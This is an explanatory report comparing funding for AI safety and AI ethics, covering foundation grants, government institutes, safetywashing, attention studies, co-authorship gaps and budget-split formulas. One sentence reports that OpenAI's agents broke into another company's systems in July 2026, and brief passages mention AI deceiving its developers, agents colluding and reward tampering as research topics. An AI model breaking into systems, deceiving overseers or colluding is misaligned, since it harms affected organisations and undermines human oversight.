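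### Company money in universities

University researchers don't answer to AI companies' managers, but many take the companies' money. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla examine these ties by comparing large technology companies with the tobacco industry. Tobacco companies funded academic research partly to improve their image and partly to find scientists who would be useful to them. Abdalla and Abdalla argue that technology companies can gain influence in similar ways, whatever their intentions.

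"The Grey Hoodie Project" searched the CVs of computer scientists at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley for grants and fellowships from fourteen large companies. Of the 83 AI researchers whose funding could be traced, 48 (58 percent) had received such money. The percentage was the same in a group of 33 who had published on AI ethics. When jobs, internships and other financial ties were also counted, the figure in the ethics group rose to 32 of 33.

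These numbers measure how common the ties were, not how they affected the research. Someone who held a company fellowship as a student counts the same as someone whose laboratory depends on the company today. The sample also leaves out the many ethics researchers in law, philosophy and sociology, who probably have fewer ties to industry. Testing for influence would require the same kind of before-and-after comparison as for ELSI grants.

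Mohamed Abdalla, Jan Philip Wahle and colleagues later studied a wider field in *The Elephant in the Room* (2023), using 78,187 publications on language technology. They found that industry's presence among authors grew by 180 percent between 2017 and 2022, so the ties were growing even before ChatGPT made the field so profitable. A few companies accounted for most of the industry papers.

University researchers depend on AI companies for more than grants. To study a leading model, they often need the company's permission, or at least an account with it. The genome project gave its data away, so its critics never needed its approval to study a DNA sequence.

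### Safety research that makes AI more capable

A company can also spend its safety budget on research that mostly improves its products. Richard Ren, Steven Basart and colleagues tried to measure this problem in *Safetywashing* (2024). They used a statistical method to combine dozens of language models' scores on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and similar abilities into one capability score per model. That score captured roughly three quarters of the variation among the models. They then checked how closely the results of popular safety tests followed it.

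Many of the safety tests measured much the same thing as the capability tests. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and ETHICS, which tests moral judgement, each had a correlation of about 0.8 with capability, where 1 would be a perfect match. A company could therefore report progress on either test just by training a bigger model. Scores on some tests of social bias did not follow capability in this way. More capable models scored as more dangerous on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons.

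Ren and colleagues conclude that safety researchers should work on problems that greater capability won't solve by itself. This is good advice for a funder trying to avoid paying for work that companies would do anyway. But a property can be important even if it correlates highly with capability, since a model that tells the truth is safer than one that doesn't, whatever the reason. A high correlation also doesn't show that a particular project was useless, because a new technique could make models more truthful at every level of capability without lowering the correlation across models.

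The best-known example of the overlap is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to produce the kind the raters prefer. Leike and other safety researchers helped develop the method in 2017. It later helped make ChatGPT pleasant enough for millions of people to use, which brought OpenAI a lot of money and encouraged its competitors. Other developers might well have found something similar a little later, so it is hard to say how much the safety researchers sped things up.

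The Superalignment plan had the same problem. An AI system that can do alignment research as well as a person can probably do a lot of other AI research too. If OpenAI had delivered all the compute and the team had succeeded, the company could have used that system to build more capable models faster.

This overlap makes any compute rule harder to enforce. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (November 2026), Westover and Sheffield tried to define which work should count towards a limit on capability research. They think the boundary is too fuzzy for a perfect definition, and they expect companies to relabel their work to get round the limit. So they would rather count some harmless work as capability research than let capability research pass as something else. They suggest that regulators could drop their proposed exemption for narrow safety work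 if it proves too hard to police.

The overlap also affects when a company should commit compute to safety. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) builds an economic model of an AI company dividing its compute. In the model, committing a constant share to safety before anyone knows how well the research will work has little downside, unless the research also advances capability.

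## How is money divided between the two fields now, and does one gain at the other's expense?

Foundations now give much more money to AI safety than to AI ethics. Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, expects to commit over $1 billion to the field in 2026. The largest coalition of foundations concerned with AI's effects on people today has promised $500 million over five years. Most of the safety money comes from donors who would probably have spent it on some other cause, so the gap doesn't show that safety has taken money from ethics. Competition is more likely inside public budgets, but there is very little evidence of it.

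### What foundations give

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million. These figures cover technical research, security and "fieldbuilding", which includes training people and starting new organisations. It counts its biosecurity grants separately.

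Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* explains that $108 million of this, about two thirds, is a base grant, and the rest depends on how well hiring goes and how much compute the researchers need.

Two other large grants show how broad the category is. Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, is getting more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI is getting $68 million over three years to collect data on AI progress, test models and study the economics of AI. Many people who never think about extinction, including economists and journalists, use its data.

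The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists what the main philanthropic funders of AI safety expect to give in 2026. Its figures add up to about $1.8 billion, but many are guesses, and some money appears twice because funders give to each other. For example, the bulletin estimates $350 million for Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors. This figure is double the amount by which a total on Longview's website grew in the first half of the year. The bulletin also puts Coefficient Giving's 2025 grants at $400 million, about $50 million more than Coefficient Giving's own figure.

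More than half of the $1.8 billion comes from one couple, Tuna and Moskovitz. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment piece by Coefficient Giving's staff, projects about $1 billion in AI grants in 2026 from their foundation, Good Ventures. If they withdrew this funding, no other donor on the bulletin's list could replace it.

On the ethics side, ten American foundations, including Ford, MacArthur, Mellon and Omidyar, launched the Humanity AI coalition in October 2025. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* lists five areas: democracy, education, culture, work and security. "Security" here includes driverless cars and automated loan decisions, so it is much closer to consumer protection than to preventing cyberattacks.

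The foundations will spend part of the $500 million through their own grant programmes and part through a pooled fund. Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) lists $8 million in first-round grants from the pooled fund, with another $10 million to follow through an open call. The AI Now Institute and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded after leaving Google, each received $500,000. Resolution's base grant alone is more than thirteen times the size of the first round.

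Much of Humanity AI's money won't pay for research. The first round included $3 million for a project that brings people together in libraries to discuss AI, and grants for art and for training journalists. The open call, which Humanity AI (2026) announced in September, is for community-led projects in education, work and the arts.

The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, is harder to classify as a safety or ethics funder. The bulletin forecasts that it will give $250 million in 2026 for "AI resilience", which covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. The effects on young people are as much an ethics subject as a safety one. The foundation is also giving $50 million to 163 local nonprofits, according to its *Supporting Communities* (2026). Those grants help charities, arts groups and newsrooms explore how to use AI. They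 could easily be counted as "AI and society" funding, but they pay for hardly any research on AI's harms.

### What governments give

In the clearest recent commitment, Britain's finance minister announced an extra £120 million in October 2026 for the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) also lists £165 million for defences against biological threats, £130 million for two cybersecurity programmes, and £10 million a year to understand how AI will change jobs and industry.

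EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) adds up the allocations with a stated total and gets £621 million. The four security items make up £415 million of that, or about two thirds. Only some of this money is for AI safety research. Part of the biological money is for tracking diseases and developing treatments, and the cybersecurity programmes use AI to protect ordinary computer systems. Only the institute's £120 million is mainly for studying the risks of AI models, and even that includes work on technical standards.

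OpenAI and Anthropic will also give the new biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million between them, mostly in credits for using their models. The credits cost the companies less than their face value if the companies have spare computing power. The funding also makes a public laboratory partly dependent on two companies whose models another public body tests.

Public money for ethics research is spread more thinly. The Dutch ELSA laboratories would cost roughly €13 million a year if all of them open. In Britain, the research programme Responsible AI UK began in 2023 with £31 million of public money. Neither figure includes the salaries of the many lawyers, philosophers and sociologists who study AI as part of an ordinary university job.

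Some public programmes serve both fields. For 2023 and 2024, the US National Science Foundation planned $20 million of grants for safe AI systems, including $5 million from Open Philanthropy. The programme covered research on monitoring AI systems, making them cope with unfamiliar situations, and inspecting their internal workings. A hospital could use the results to catch a diagnostic system's mistakes, and a safety researcher could use them to look for signs of deception.

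### Why there is no reliable ratio

The table sets out the main figures and what they include.

| Funder or programme | Amount | Period | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | over $1 billion | commitments expected in 2026 | technical safety, security, training and new organisations |
| Humanity AI | $500 million | five years | research, advocacy, journalism, education, arts and community projects |
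| UK AI Security Institute | £120 million extra | not stated | testing, research and technical standards |
| UK work on jobs and industry | £10 million | each year | AI's economic effects |
| Dutch ELSA laboratories | about €66 million | five years per laboratory | ethical, legal and social research, often with companies |
| Responsible AI UK | £31 million | from 2023 | research on responsible and trustworthy AI |

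Coefficient Giving's $1 billion and Humanity AI's $100 million a year are not directly comparable, because the first is a total of commitments, some of which will take several years to spend, and the second is an annual average. Dividing one by the other gives safety ten times as much as ethics. If every grant Coefficient Giving made in 2026 lasted three years, it would pay out about $330 million a year on them, and the ratio would be closer to three to one. That estimate excludes what Coefficient Giving is still paying on earlier grants and what all the other safety funders spend.

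Counting company spending would change the ratio again. Anthropic alone seems to spend heavily on compute for safety, and the big AI companies don't publish a comparable figure for ethics. Counting university salaries would raise the ethics total more than the safety total, since more ethics researchers have permanent academic jobs.

Even so, AI safety clearly receives more philanthropic money. To match Coefficient Giving's lower figure of $330 million a year, foundations outside Humanity AI would have to spend another $230 million a year on AI ethics, and no known programme comes close to that. It is less certain which field receives more once university and government funding is included.

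### New names for the government institutes

Governments can also change what a budget is for without changing its size. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of Parliament's science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech". His department would handle those through other work, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a competition.

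Kyle's priorities include chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, but also fraud and child sexual abuse, which AI already makes worse. The change therefore wasn't simply a gain for safety at the expense of ethics. The institute got a new team to work on criminal misuse with the interior ministry. Kyle also wrote that the government couldn't ignore possible risks from AI models themselves, as well as from people misusing them. So the institute kept its work on catastrophic risk, took on more work on some current harms, and dropped others.

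People disagreed about how much had changed. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said its focus had been on security from the start (Fortune, 2025). In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group that studies AI's effects on society, objected to the change. Hogarth may be right that bias was never a large part of the institute's work, in which case little money moved. But the alternative Kyle offered, the Fairness Innovation Challenge, had launched in 2023 with up to £400,000, less than one percent of the sum the institute would gain in 2026.

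The change seems to have been political. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* presented the change as part of a plan for economic growth, alongside a new agreement with Anthropic. Ministers wanted AI companies to invest in Britain and voters to see the institute as protection against criminals. The change didn't come from safety researchers winning an argument with ethics researchers over a shared budget.

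The United States made a similar change that June, when the Department of Commerce announced in *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations" had been "used under the guise of national security" (quoted by CIO Dive). The centre would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025).

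Bias is missing from that list, but so is the possibility that people lose control of an AI system, which is the central worry of many safety researchers. A sceptical official could refuse to study it on the grounds that nobody has demonstrated it yet. (That would have been easier to argue in 2025 than after OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026.)

Ethics researchers in the United States had already lost funding more directly. In April 2025 the National Science Foundation began cancelling grants that no longer matched its priorities, including those for research on misinformation and on diversity, equity and inclusion. Both subjects overlap with AI ethics. The government cancelled the grants because it disapproved of the subjects, and there is no sign that it wanted the money for alignment. If anything, the American changes suggest that both fields can lose funding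 when a government turns against regulation.

### When a minimum changes spending

A reserved share protects a field only if the funder would otherwise have spent less on it. Suppose an agency has a budget of 100 and would have spent 30 on AI safety anyway. A rule requiring it to spend at least 20 on safety changes nothing, though the agency can announce that it has protected 20 percent of its budget for safety. A rule requiring at least 40 adds 10. The gain is the minimum minus what the agency would have spent anyway, or zero if that is negative.

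The extra 10 has to come from the other 70. If ethics research was getting 10 of that 70 and the agency cuts everything there in proportion, ethics falls to about 8.6. If the managers decide that safety and ethics are much the same and take the whole 10 from ethics, ethics falls to zero. So a minimum for one field may harm the other a little or a great deal, depending on how similar the managers think the two fields are.

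Outside donors can also undo part of the gain. Coefficient Giving looks for neglected problems, so if its staff think Britain's extra £120 million will pay for enough testing of AI models, they may sensibly move some of their own testing grants to other subjects. Total funding for testing would then rise by less than £120 million.

It is also unclear how much of Humanity AI's $500 million is new money. The Ford and MacArthur foundations were supporting AI ethics groups well before they joined the coalition, and each gave Gebru's institute $1 million in 2021. The coalition describes its grants as new investments, but some, especially those the foundations make through their own programmes, could be renewals they would have made anyway.

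### Committed donors and shared budgets

In *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?* (2018), the AI safety researcher Viktoriya Krakovna argued that AI funding is more like "two growing pies that don't overlap very much" than the single pot critics of safety research often assume. She pointed out that the main safety donors of the time, such as Open Philanthropy and Elon Musk, cared specifically about advanced AI. They would have been unlikely to pay for research that had no bearing on it, so their grants weren't taking money from work on algorithmic bias.

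Krakovna had a stake in this conclusion, but the figures for 2026 mostly support it. Coefficient Giving also funds work on global health, farm animals and biosecurity. If it stopped funding AI safety, those causes would probably gain far more than AI ethics would. Farm animal work is perhaps more likely than AI ethics to have lost money to AI safety, although Coefficient Giving says it is increasing its spending on farm animals too.

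Funding for the two fields overlaps slightly. The Packard Foundation, a founding member of Humanity AI, has given $450,000 to the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where leading scientists discuss AI risks, according to Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*. In the other direction, Coefficient Giving offered $10–30 million in 2026 for work on AI's effects on health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries, according to Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026). That is at most 3 percent of what it expects to spend on AI safety. At these two foundations, a grant to one field could in principle have gone to the other, but the sums are small.

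Funding for both fields may grow a lot. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports a projection by Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, that wealth from AI companies could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. That depends on Anthropic and OpenAI going public, and the money would go to every kind of cause. People who got rich at AI companies will probably be more interested in funding safety than ethics research that criticises their former employers, so the gap between the fields could widen even if both receive more.

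A research council with a shared public budget, by contrast, has to take money from other work to add a programme on catastrophic risk, unless its government increases the total. The people deciding aren't committed to either field, so they can be persuaded to move money between them. The critics' worry that one field gains at the other's expense is most reasonable here. The American nanotechnology budgets are consistent with that worry but don't prove it.

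### Does talk of extinction draw attention away from current harms?

Most of the evidence on competition concerns attention rather than money, because attention is easier to measure. Warnings about extinction from AI became much more prominent in the spring of 2023, after the release of GPT-4 and two widely reported public statements by researchers. That October, Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI, warned that such talk could shift "valuable resources and legislative attention". If it did, signs of the shift should have appeared soon afterwards.

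In policy the signs were mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI that autumn covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as catastrophic risks, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". But at Britain's AI Safety Summit a few days later, three of the four discussions of risk covered subjects related to extinction, and only one covered threats to democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing international bodies and national governments could deal better with those other harms. A summit agenda is more like a fixed budget than an executive order is, because it has a limited number of places, while officials can lengthen an order to cover more subjects.

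Google searches also give little support to Buolamwini's fear. People searched more for "AI ethics", "algorithmic bias" and copyright after the spring of 2023 than in the months between ChatGPT's launch and the warnings, though less for autonomous weapons. General excitement about AI could explain the increases. After allowing for searches about AI in general, a one-standard-deviation rise in searches about extinction went with a rise of 0.3 standard deviations in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League and a fall of 0.3 in searches about copyright. For most other subjects, the relationship was too weak to distinguish from zero. The calculation assumes that nothing else drove both kinds of search, which is unlikely in a year with so much AI news.

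Emily Bender, Arvind Narayanan and Meredith Whittaker, all prominent critics of the extinction warnings, gained Twitter followers unusually fast around that time. Journalists writing about extinction need someone to quote on the other side, so the warnings may have helped their critics find an audience.

The evidence on grants is the most relevant to budgets, but it covers only a few organisations. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, several months after the warnings, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. Ford's grants to Gebru's institute rose from about $330,000 a year to $550,000. That November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on current harms. Foundations plan grants months ahead, so the August grants are weak evidence about slower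 effects, but a delayed collapse in funding looks unlikely because Humanity AI promised a larger sum two years later.

Environmental politics is a poor comparison for AI safety and AI ethics. Campaigners against overfishing or habitat loss seldom accuse climate scientists of distracting the public, but most of those campaigners also believe that climate change is a serious danger. Many AI ethics researchers think that extinction from AI is fanciful, so they have more reason to resent money spent on preventing it.

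The best experimental evidence comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi. It reports three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people in total. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias. In every condition, people worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

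This is good evidence against a simple version of the distraction claim, in which people have a limited amount of worry and use it up on extinction. It can't show what happens to budgets, because a survey participant can be very worried about both problems, but an official who spends part of £10 million on one has less left for the other. The participants also read a few headlines once, while officials hear from lobbyists, scientists and ministers for years.

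A more useful experiment would ask officials to divide a fixed sum between several AI programmes after reading different material. Better still, someone could compare research agencies that started safety programmes with similar agencies that didn't, and track their ethics grants over the next five years. The comparison would also need to record the agencies' total budgets, since new safety money might come with a larger total or be taken from computer science.

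### Competition for people

People are in short supply as well as money. Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that its own growth depends mainly on hiring more staff. If the two fields want the same researchers, AI safety can draw them away from AI ethics even if funding for ethics stays the same.

Krakovna thought this effect was negligible in 2018, partly because safety research was still very small and partly because the fields attracted different people. Someone who cares most about social justice is more likely to study bias than superintelligence. This difference in interests probably still separates most sociologists and lawyers from safety research, but it matters less for computer scientists, who can move between fairness, interpretability and alignment without much retraining. Resolution says it pays much more than universities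 and nonprofits normally do, and a university department that studies biased algorithms would struggle to match its salaries.

Eric Lander's warning that the genome project would distort bioethics applies to people as much as to money. A philosopher who spent three years on an ELSI grant writing about genetic privacy had less time for other subjects, and graduate students could see which subjects led to jobs.

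Rachel Fabi and Daniel Goldberg make a broader version of this complaint in *Bioethics, (Funding) Priorities, and the Perpetuation of Injustice* (2022). They argue that bioethics funders favour new technologies over the social conditions that cause much ill health, such as structural racism, and that this has made the field's priorities unjust. Their argument depends partly on a view about what bioethics ought to study, and uneven funding doesn't by itself prove that anyone changed subject. Still, a field could easily drift towards genomics if a law guaranteed money for genomics and nothing comparable existed for poverty.

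On this view, both AI fields could grow at the expense of subjects unrelated to AI, and some funders are openly trying to make this happen. Coefficient Giving has approved $10 million for the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman to set up an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Humanity AI wants applications from people who "have not typically seen themselves as having a role in shaping AI", including teachers, artists and workers. A labour organisation that wins one of these grants may spend less time on wages or workplace injuries, and that loss would not appear in either AI field's budget.

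## Should AI safety and AI ethics share one protected budget or have two?

The best arrangement is probably a guaranteed minimum for each field, with the rest of the money open to both. Under a single budget, the larger field can easily take nearly everything, while a fixed split can lead funders to support weak proposals in one field and reject strong ones in the other. Under any of these arrangements, funders must still judge how much each field matters, which is what people mostly disagree about.

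### The case for one budget

The two fields work on many of the same problems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers. Researchers in both fields try to find out what people value, make AI systems act on it, and explain how a system reached a decision. Both also worry that benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, don't measure what they are supposed to. Ethics researchers complain that many benchmarks lack a definition of what they measure. Safety researchers have found that a tool for detecting whether a model treats a sentence as true may only detect whether the sentence contains a negation. With two budgets, funders could pay twice for much the same work on testing.

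A better reason to fund the fields together is that a safeguard against one problem can make another worse. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite evidence that methods for reducing toxic language have biased models against marginalised groups. They also cite a proof that it is harder to make a learning system both robust and private than to make it only one of the two. Two separate committees could each fund a safeguard and leave nobody responsible for checking whether the safeguards conflict.

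A joint budget might also attract more political support. Bristow and colleagues note that the safety and ethics communities both want stronger regulation and back many of the same proposals. Leclerc, in *Closing the Gap*, argues that the quarrel between them helps a lobby that wants hardly any regulation, including a political fund with a $125 million target. The argument is plausible, but Leclerc admits that some ethics researchers think AI companies use safety tests as a shield against criticism, and those researchers may not want to join a coalition with the safety community.

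A single committee could judge a study of chatbots and self-harm on its quality, without having to decide whether it counts as safety or ethics.

### The case for two

A joint committee has to compare proposals that rest on very different evidence. Someone auditing a hiring system can count how many qualified applicants it rejected, while someone studying whether a future AI system might deceive its developers usually has to rely on artificial tests of today's models. Few reviewers can judge both kinds of work well, and some reject the other field's premise. Häggström quotes Meredith Whittaker, who calls extinction from AI "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". A reviewer who agreed with her would have to give most proposals on the subject a low score, however good their methods. A reviewer who expects AI to kill everyone within ten years may see little value in a better hiring audit.

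An ethics project can sometimes help people before its grant runs out, while an alignment project may help only if much more capable systems arrive. A committee will tend to favour an ethics project such as an audit when it wants results to show its minister, but may favour alignment when it has just read about a frightening experiment.

Coefficient Giving keeps separate budgets for a similar reason. *Worldview Diversification* describes how it divides money among four broad outlooks, including one focused on present-day health and wellbeing and one on global catastrophes. Its staff think there may be no neutral scale for comparing outlooks that disagree about whose welfare counts, and they expect the best opportunities in each to run out as spending rises. They accept that if one outlook were clearly much better, dividing the money would waste some of it. AI ethics isn't one of the four,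 so the policy supports separate budgets in principle but gives ethics researchers no money.

Separate budgets can also protect a weaker field. The European Research Council, for example, used to divide money between its review panels within three broad domains. After a 2014 reform, panels from all three competed for the same pool, and each received money in proportion to the applications it attracted. Adda and Ottaviani (2023), in *Grantmaking, Grading on a Curve, and the Paradox of Relative Evaluation*, report that funding for social sciences and humanities panels then rose by 60 percent and life sciences funding fell by 20 percent.

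Adda and Ottaviani argue that where reviewers agree on what is good, weaker researchers expect to lose and don't apply. Where reviewers often disagree, more people take a chance and apply, and the council's formula gives more money to fields with more applications. They estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in this disagreement raised a field's share of the budget by about 0.4 standard deviations. They measured the disagreement with Norwegian review data, in which the social sciences were among the less predictable fields. So under a formula like this, AI ethics might do better than its supporters fear, but not necessarily because it had better proposals.

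### How separate are the researchers?

The best-known evidence of a gap between the fields is *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and an AI model to pick out those on safety or ethics. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. A paper counted as safety if it matched only safety keywords, as ethics if it matched only ethics keywords, and as mixed if it matched both. Roytburg and Miller classified each author the same way, based on all of that author's papers.

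Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one field. The figure would be about 50 percent if safety and ethics authors chose partners without regard to field.

However, the 83 percent figure probably doesn't count mixed authors as a separate group, though they made up just over half of the 4,564 authors. Of the collaborations involving a safety author, 73.5 percent were with another safety author, and the equivalent figure for ethics was 68.2 percent. If there were 1,000 collaborations between safety authors, these percentages would imply about 361 between the fields and 773 between ethics authors. Then 1,773 of 2,134 collaborations would be within one field, which is 83.1 percent, exactly the published figure, without counting any mixed authors. Roytburg and Miller may have left these authors out or assigned each of them to the nearer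 field. Either way, they haven't shown that four fifths of all collaborations are between people who work on only one of the two subjects.

The number of mixed authors may be too high. "Explainability" is on the safety list and "transparency" is on the ethics list, so someone who only studies how to explain loan decisions could count as mixed.

Roytburg and Miller also measured how often a chain of co-authors connects two researchers. Within five links, they could connect 16.9 percent of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5 percent when they shuffled the labels at random, and only 15.0 percent of pairs within ethics. AI ethics researchers are therefore poorly connected to each other as well as to safety researchers, which is unsurprising in a field that includes lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists.

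When Roytburg and Miller removed the 100 best-connected authors, the share of paths between AI safety and AI ethics that ran through the top 1 percent fell to zero, but the same happened in their randomised networks. About 82 percent of the shortest paths between the fields still ran through the top 5 percent. Leclerc misreads this result as showing that the connection between the fields drops to zero without the top 1 percent of linking authors.

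Roytburg and Miller propose three remedies:

- benchmarks that require a model to resist misuse and treat groups fairly at the same time
- conference tracks and workshops that require technical and social scientists to write papers together, with reviewers from both fields
- research that combines methods, such as using tools for inspecting a model's internal workings to audit it for bias

### Does the gap justify joint funding?

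A lack of joint papers is weak evidence for a joint budget. Chemists and historians rarely write papers together, but that is not a reason to merge their funding. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found many subjects that belong almost entirely to one field. Ethics researchers study facial recognition, the management of workers by algorithm, and people's ability to challenge automated decisions. Safety researchers study AI agents that collude with each other and outsiders who tamper with an agent's reward signals. These differences would remain even if both groups applied to the same committee.

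Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also classed 95.4 percent of the papers as "disengaged" from the other field. Some of this disengagement may be reasonable, since someone proposing a new measure of fairness may have no reason to discuss alignment. An AI model did the initial scoring, and the researchers' own scores agreed only moderately with the model's until they read its explanations and changed some of their scores.

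Leclerc blames the funders for the gap. Leclerc imagines a researcher who wants to examine the internal workings of language models to find out how they encode racial bias. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for technical safety research listed 21 directions, none framed around racial bias, and Humanity AI's five priorities don't mention this sort of technical work. The researcher might have to play down half the project to please either funder. This is believable, but Leclerc doesn't cite a proposal that failed for this reason. Humanity AI also started only in October 2025, too late to have caused the pattern in Roytburg and Miller's papers.

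The evidence supports paying for particular projects that cross the boundary. It doesn't support making every safety proposal compete with every ethics proposal.

### How much should each field get?

Suppose that each doubling of a field's money brings the same benefit, so that going from $10 million to $20 million helps as much as going from $20 million to $40 million. Economists call these logarithmic returns. Let *x* be the share of the budget that goes to safety, and let *a* and *b* be the weights a funder gives to safety and ethics. The total value is then

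*a* ln(*x*) + *b* ln(1 − *x*).

At the best split, an extra dollar does the same amount of good in both fields, so *a*/*x* = *b*/(1 − *x*), which gives *x* = *a*/(*a* + *b*).

The split depends mostly on the weights, which reflect how likely someone thinks a catastrophe is, how much research could reduce the danger, how bad current harms are, and how much people not yet born should count. A reader who takes extinction seriously might give safety a weight of 4 and ethics a weight of 1, and should then put $80 million of a $100 million budget into safety. Another who thinks extinction is fanciful might reverse the weights, which would leave safety with $20 million. The two readers differ by $60 million even though both applied the same formula correctly.

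They could also argue about the formula. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* explains that returns are logarithmic when each halving of the standard that projects have to meet doubles the total funders can spend. According to the same post, Open Philanthropy assumed logarithmic returns by default in its grantmaking, but in 2021 it used a flatter curve for GiveWell, which recommends global health charities. Returns diminish more slowly on that curve, so it makes sense to concentrate money on the field with the higher weight. The best ratio of safety to ethics spending becomes (*a*/*b*) raised to the power 1/0.375. The table shows how much of the $100 million would go to safety.

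| Weights (safety : ethics) | Logarithmic returns | Flatter curve |
|---|---|---|
| 4 : 1 | $80 million | $97.6 million |
| 1 : 1 | $50 million | $50 million |
| 1 : 4 | $20 million | $2.4 million |

Changing the curve shifts each of the two readers' allocations by about $18 million and widens the gap between them. If both gave the fields equal weight, they would agree on $50 million whichever curve they used. Bristow and colleagues also trace much of the argument over resources to how likely each side thinks it is that people will lose control of AI, a judgment that belongs in the weights.

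The formula applies to everything spent on the two fields, so a new funder also has to consider what others already give. Someone who thinks safety matters more can therefore still want a public budget to favour ethics. Suppose other funders spend $300 million a year on safety and $100 million on ethics, which is roughly the pattern in philanthropy. A new fund of $100 million would bring the total to $500 million. With weights of 4 to 1 in favour of safety, safety's share of the total is $400 million, so it should get the whole new fund. With weights of 3 to 1, it should get $75 million of the fund. With weights of 1.5 to 1, all the new money should go to ethics, because safety's share is the $300 million it already has.

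If Coefficient Giving's staff are right that some values have no common scale, nobody can fully justify the weights *a* and *b*. The formula is still useful, because anyone who proposes a split can use it to calculate the weights that split implies and check whether they agree with them.

### Three ways to divide $100 million

Public agencies usually divide money according to the proposals they receive, not by weights. Suppose an agency has $100 million and receives 500 proposals for $1 million each, 400 from safety researchers and 100 from ethics researchers. Both groups send the same mix of strong and weak proposals. The table compares three rules.

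| Rule | Safety | Ethics | Safety proposals funded | Ethics proposals funded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open competition | $80 million | $20 million | 20% | 20% |
| Fixed 50:50 split | $50 million | $50 million | 12.5% | 50% |
| Minimum of 25% each, rest open | $75 million | $25 million | 19% | 25% |

Open competition funds the best fifth of each field. With the 50:50 split, the agency turns down 30 safety proposals that would have won an open competition and funds 30 weaker ethics proposals instead. With the 25 percent minimums, it makes only five such swaps.

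In the last row, the agency funds the best 25 proposals from each field and then the best 50 of those left. All 50 are safety proposals, because the minimum already covers more ethics proposals than would have won in an open competition. If the agency instead held a separate competition for the remaining $50 million, with new proposals in the same four-to-one ratio, safety would get $65 million in total and ethics $35 million. The choice shifts $10 million between the fields, so an agency should decide which version it means before it announces the rule.

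The calculation favours open competition only if the number of good proposals is a fair guide to how much money a field deserves. It may not be, because a field with generous donors can train more researchers, who then write more proposals and win more public money. The reader who gives ethics four times the weight of safety would see the four-to-one ratio of proposals as evidence of past neglect.

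### What survives if one field loses political support?

A new government may dislike the term "AI ethics", as the administration that cancelled American grants on misinformation and diversity might. The effect on funding would then depend on whether officials can cancel a field's share by themselves or the share is fixed in law.

| Rule | Officials can cancel the ethics share | The law protects each share |
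|---|---|---|
| Open competition | Safety $100 million, ethics nothing | Safety $100 million, ethics nothing |
| Fixed 50:50 split | Safety $50 million, ethics nothing | Safety $50 million, ethics $50 million |
| Minimum of 25% each, rest open | Safety $75 million, ethics nothing | Safety $75 million, ethics $25 million |

The table assumes that money from a cancelled share leaves the programme and that officials keep ethics proposals out of any open competition. Under open competition, the total remains, but there is no ethics share for the law to protect. Officials could cut ethics funding without announcing it by changing the selection criteria, and still report spending $100 million.

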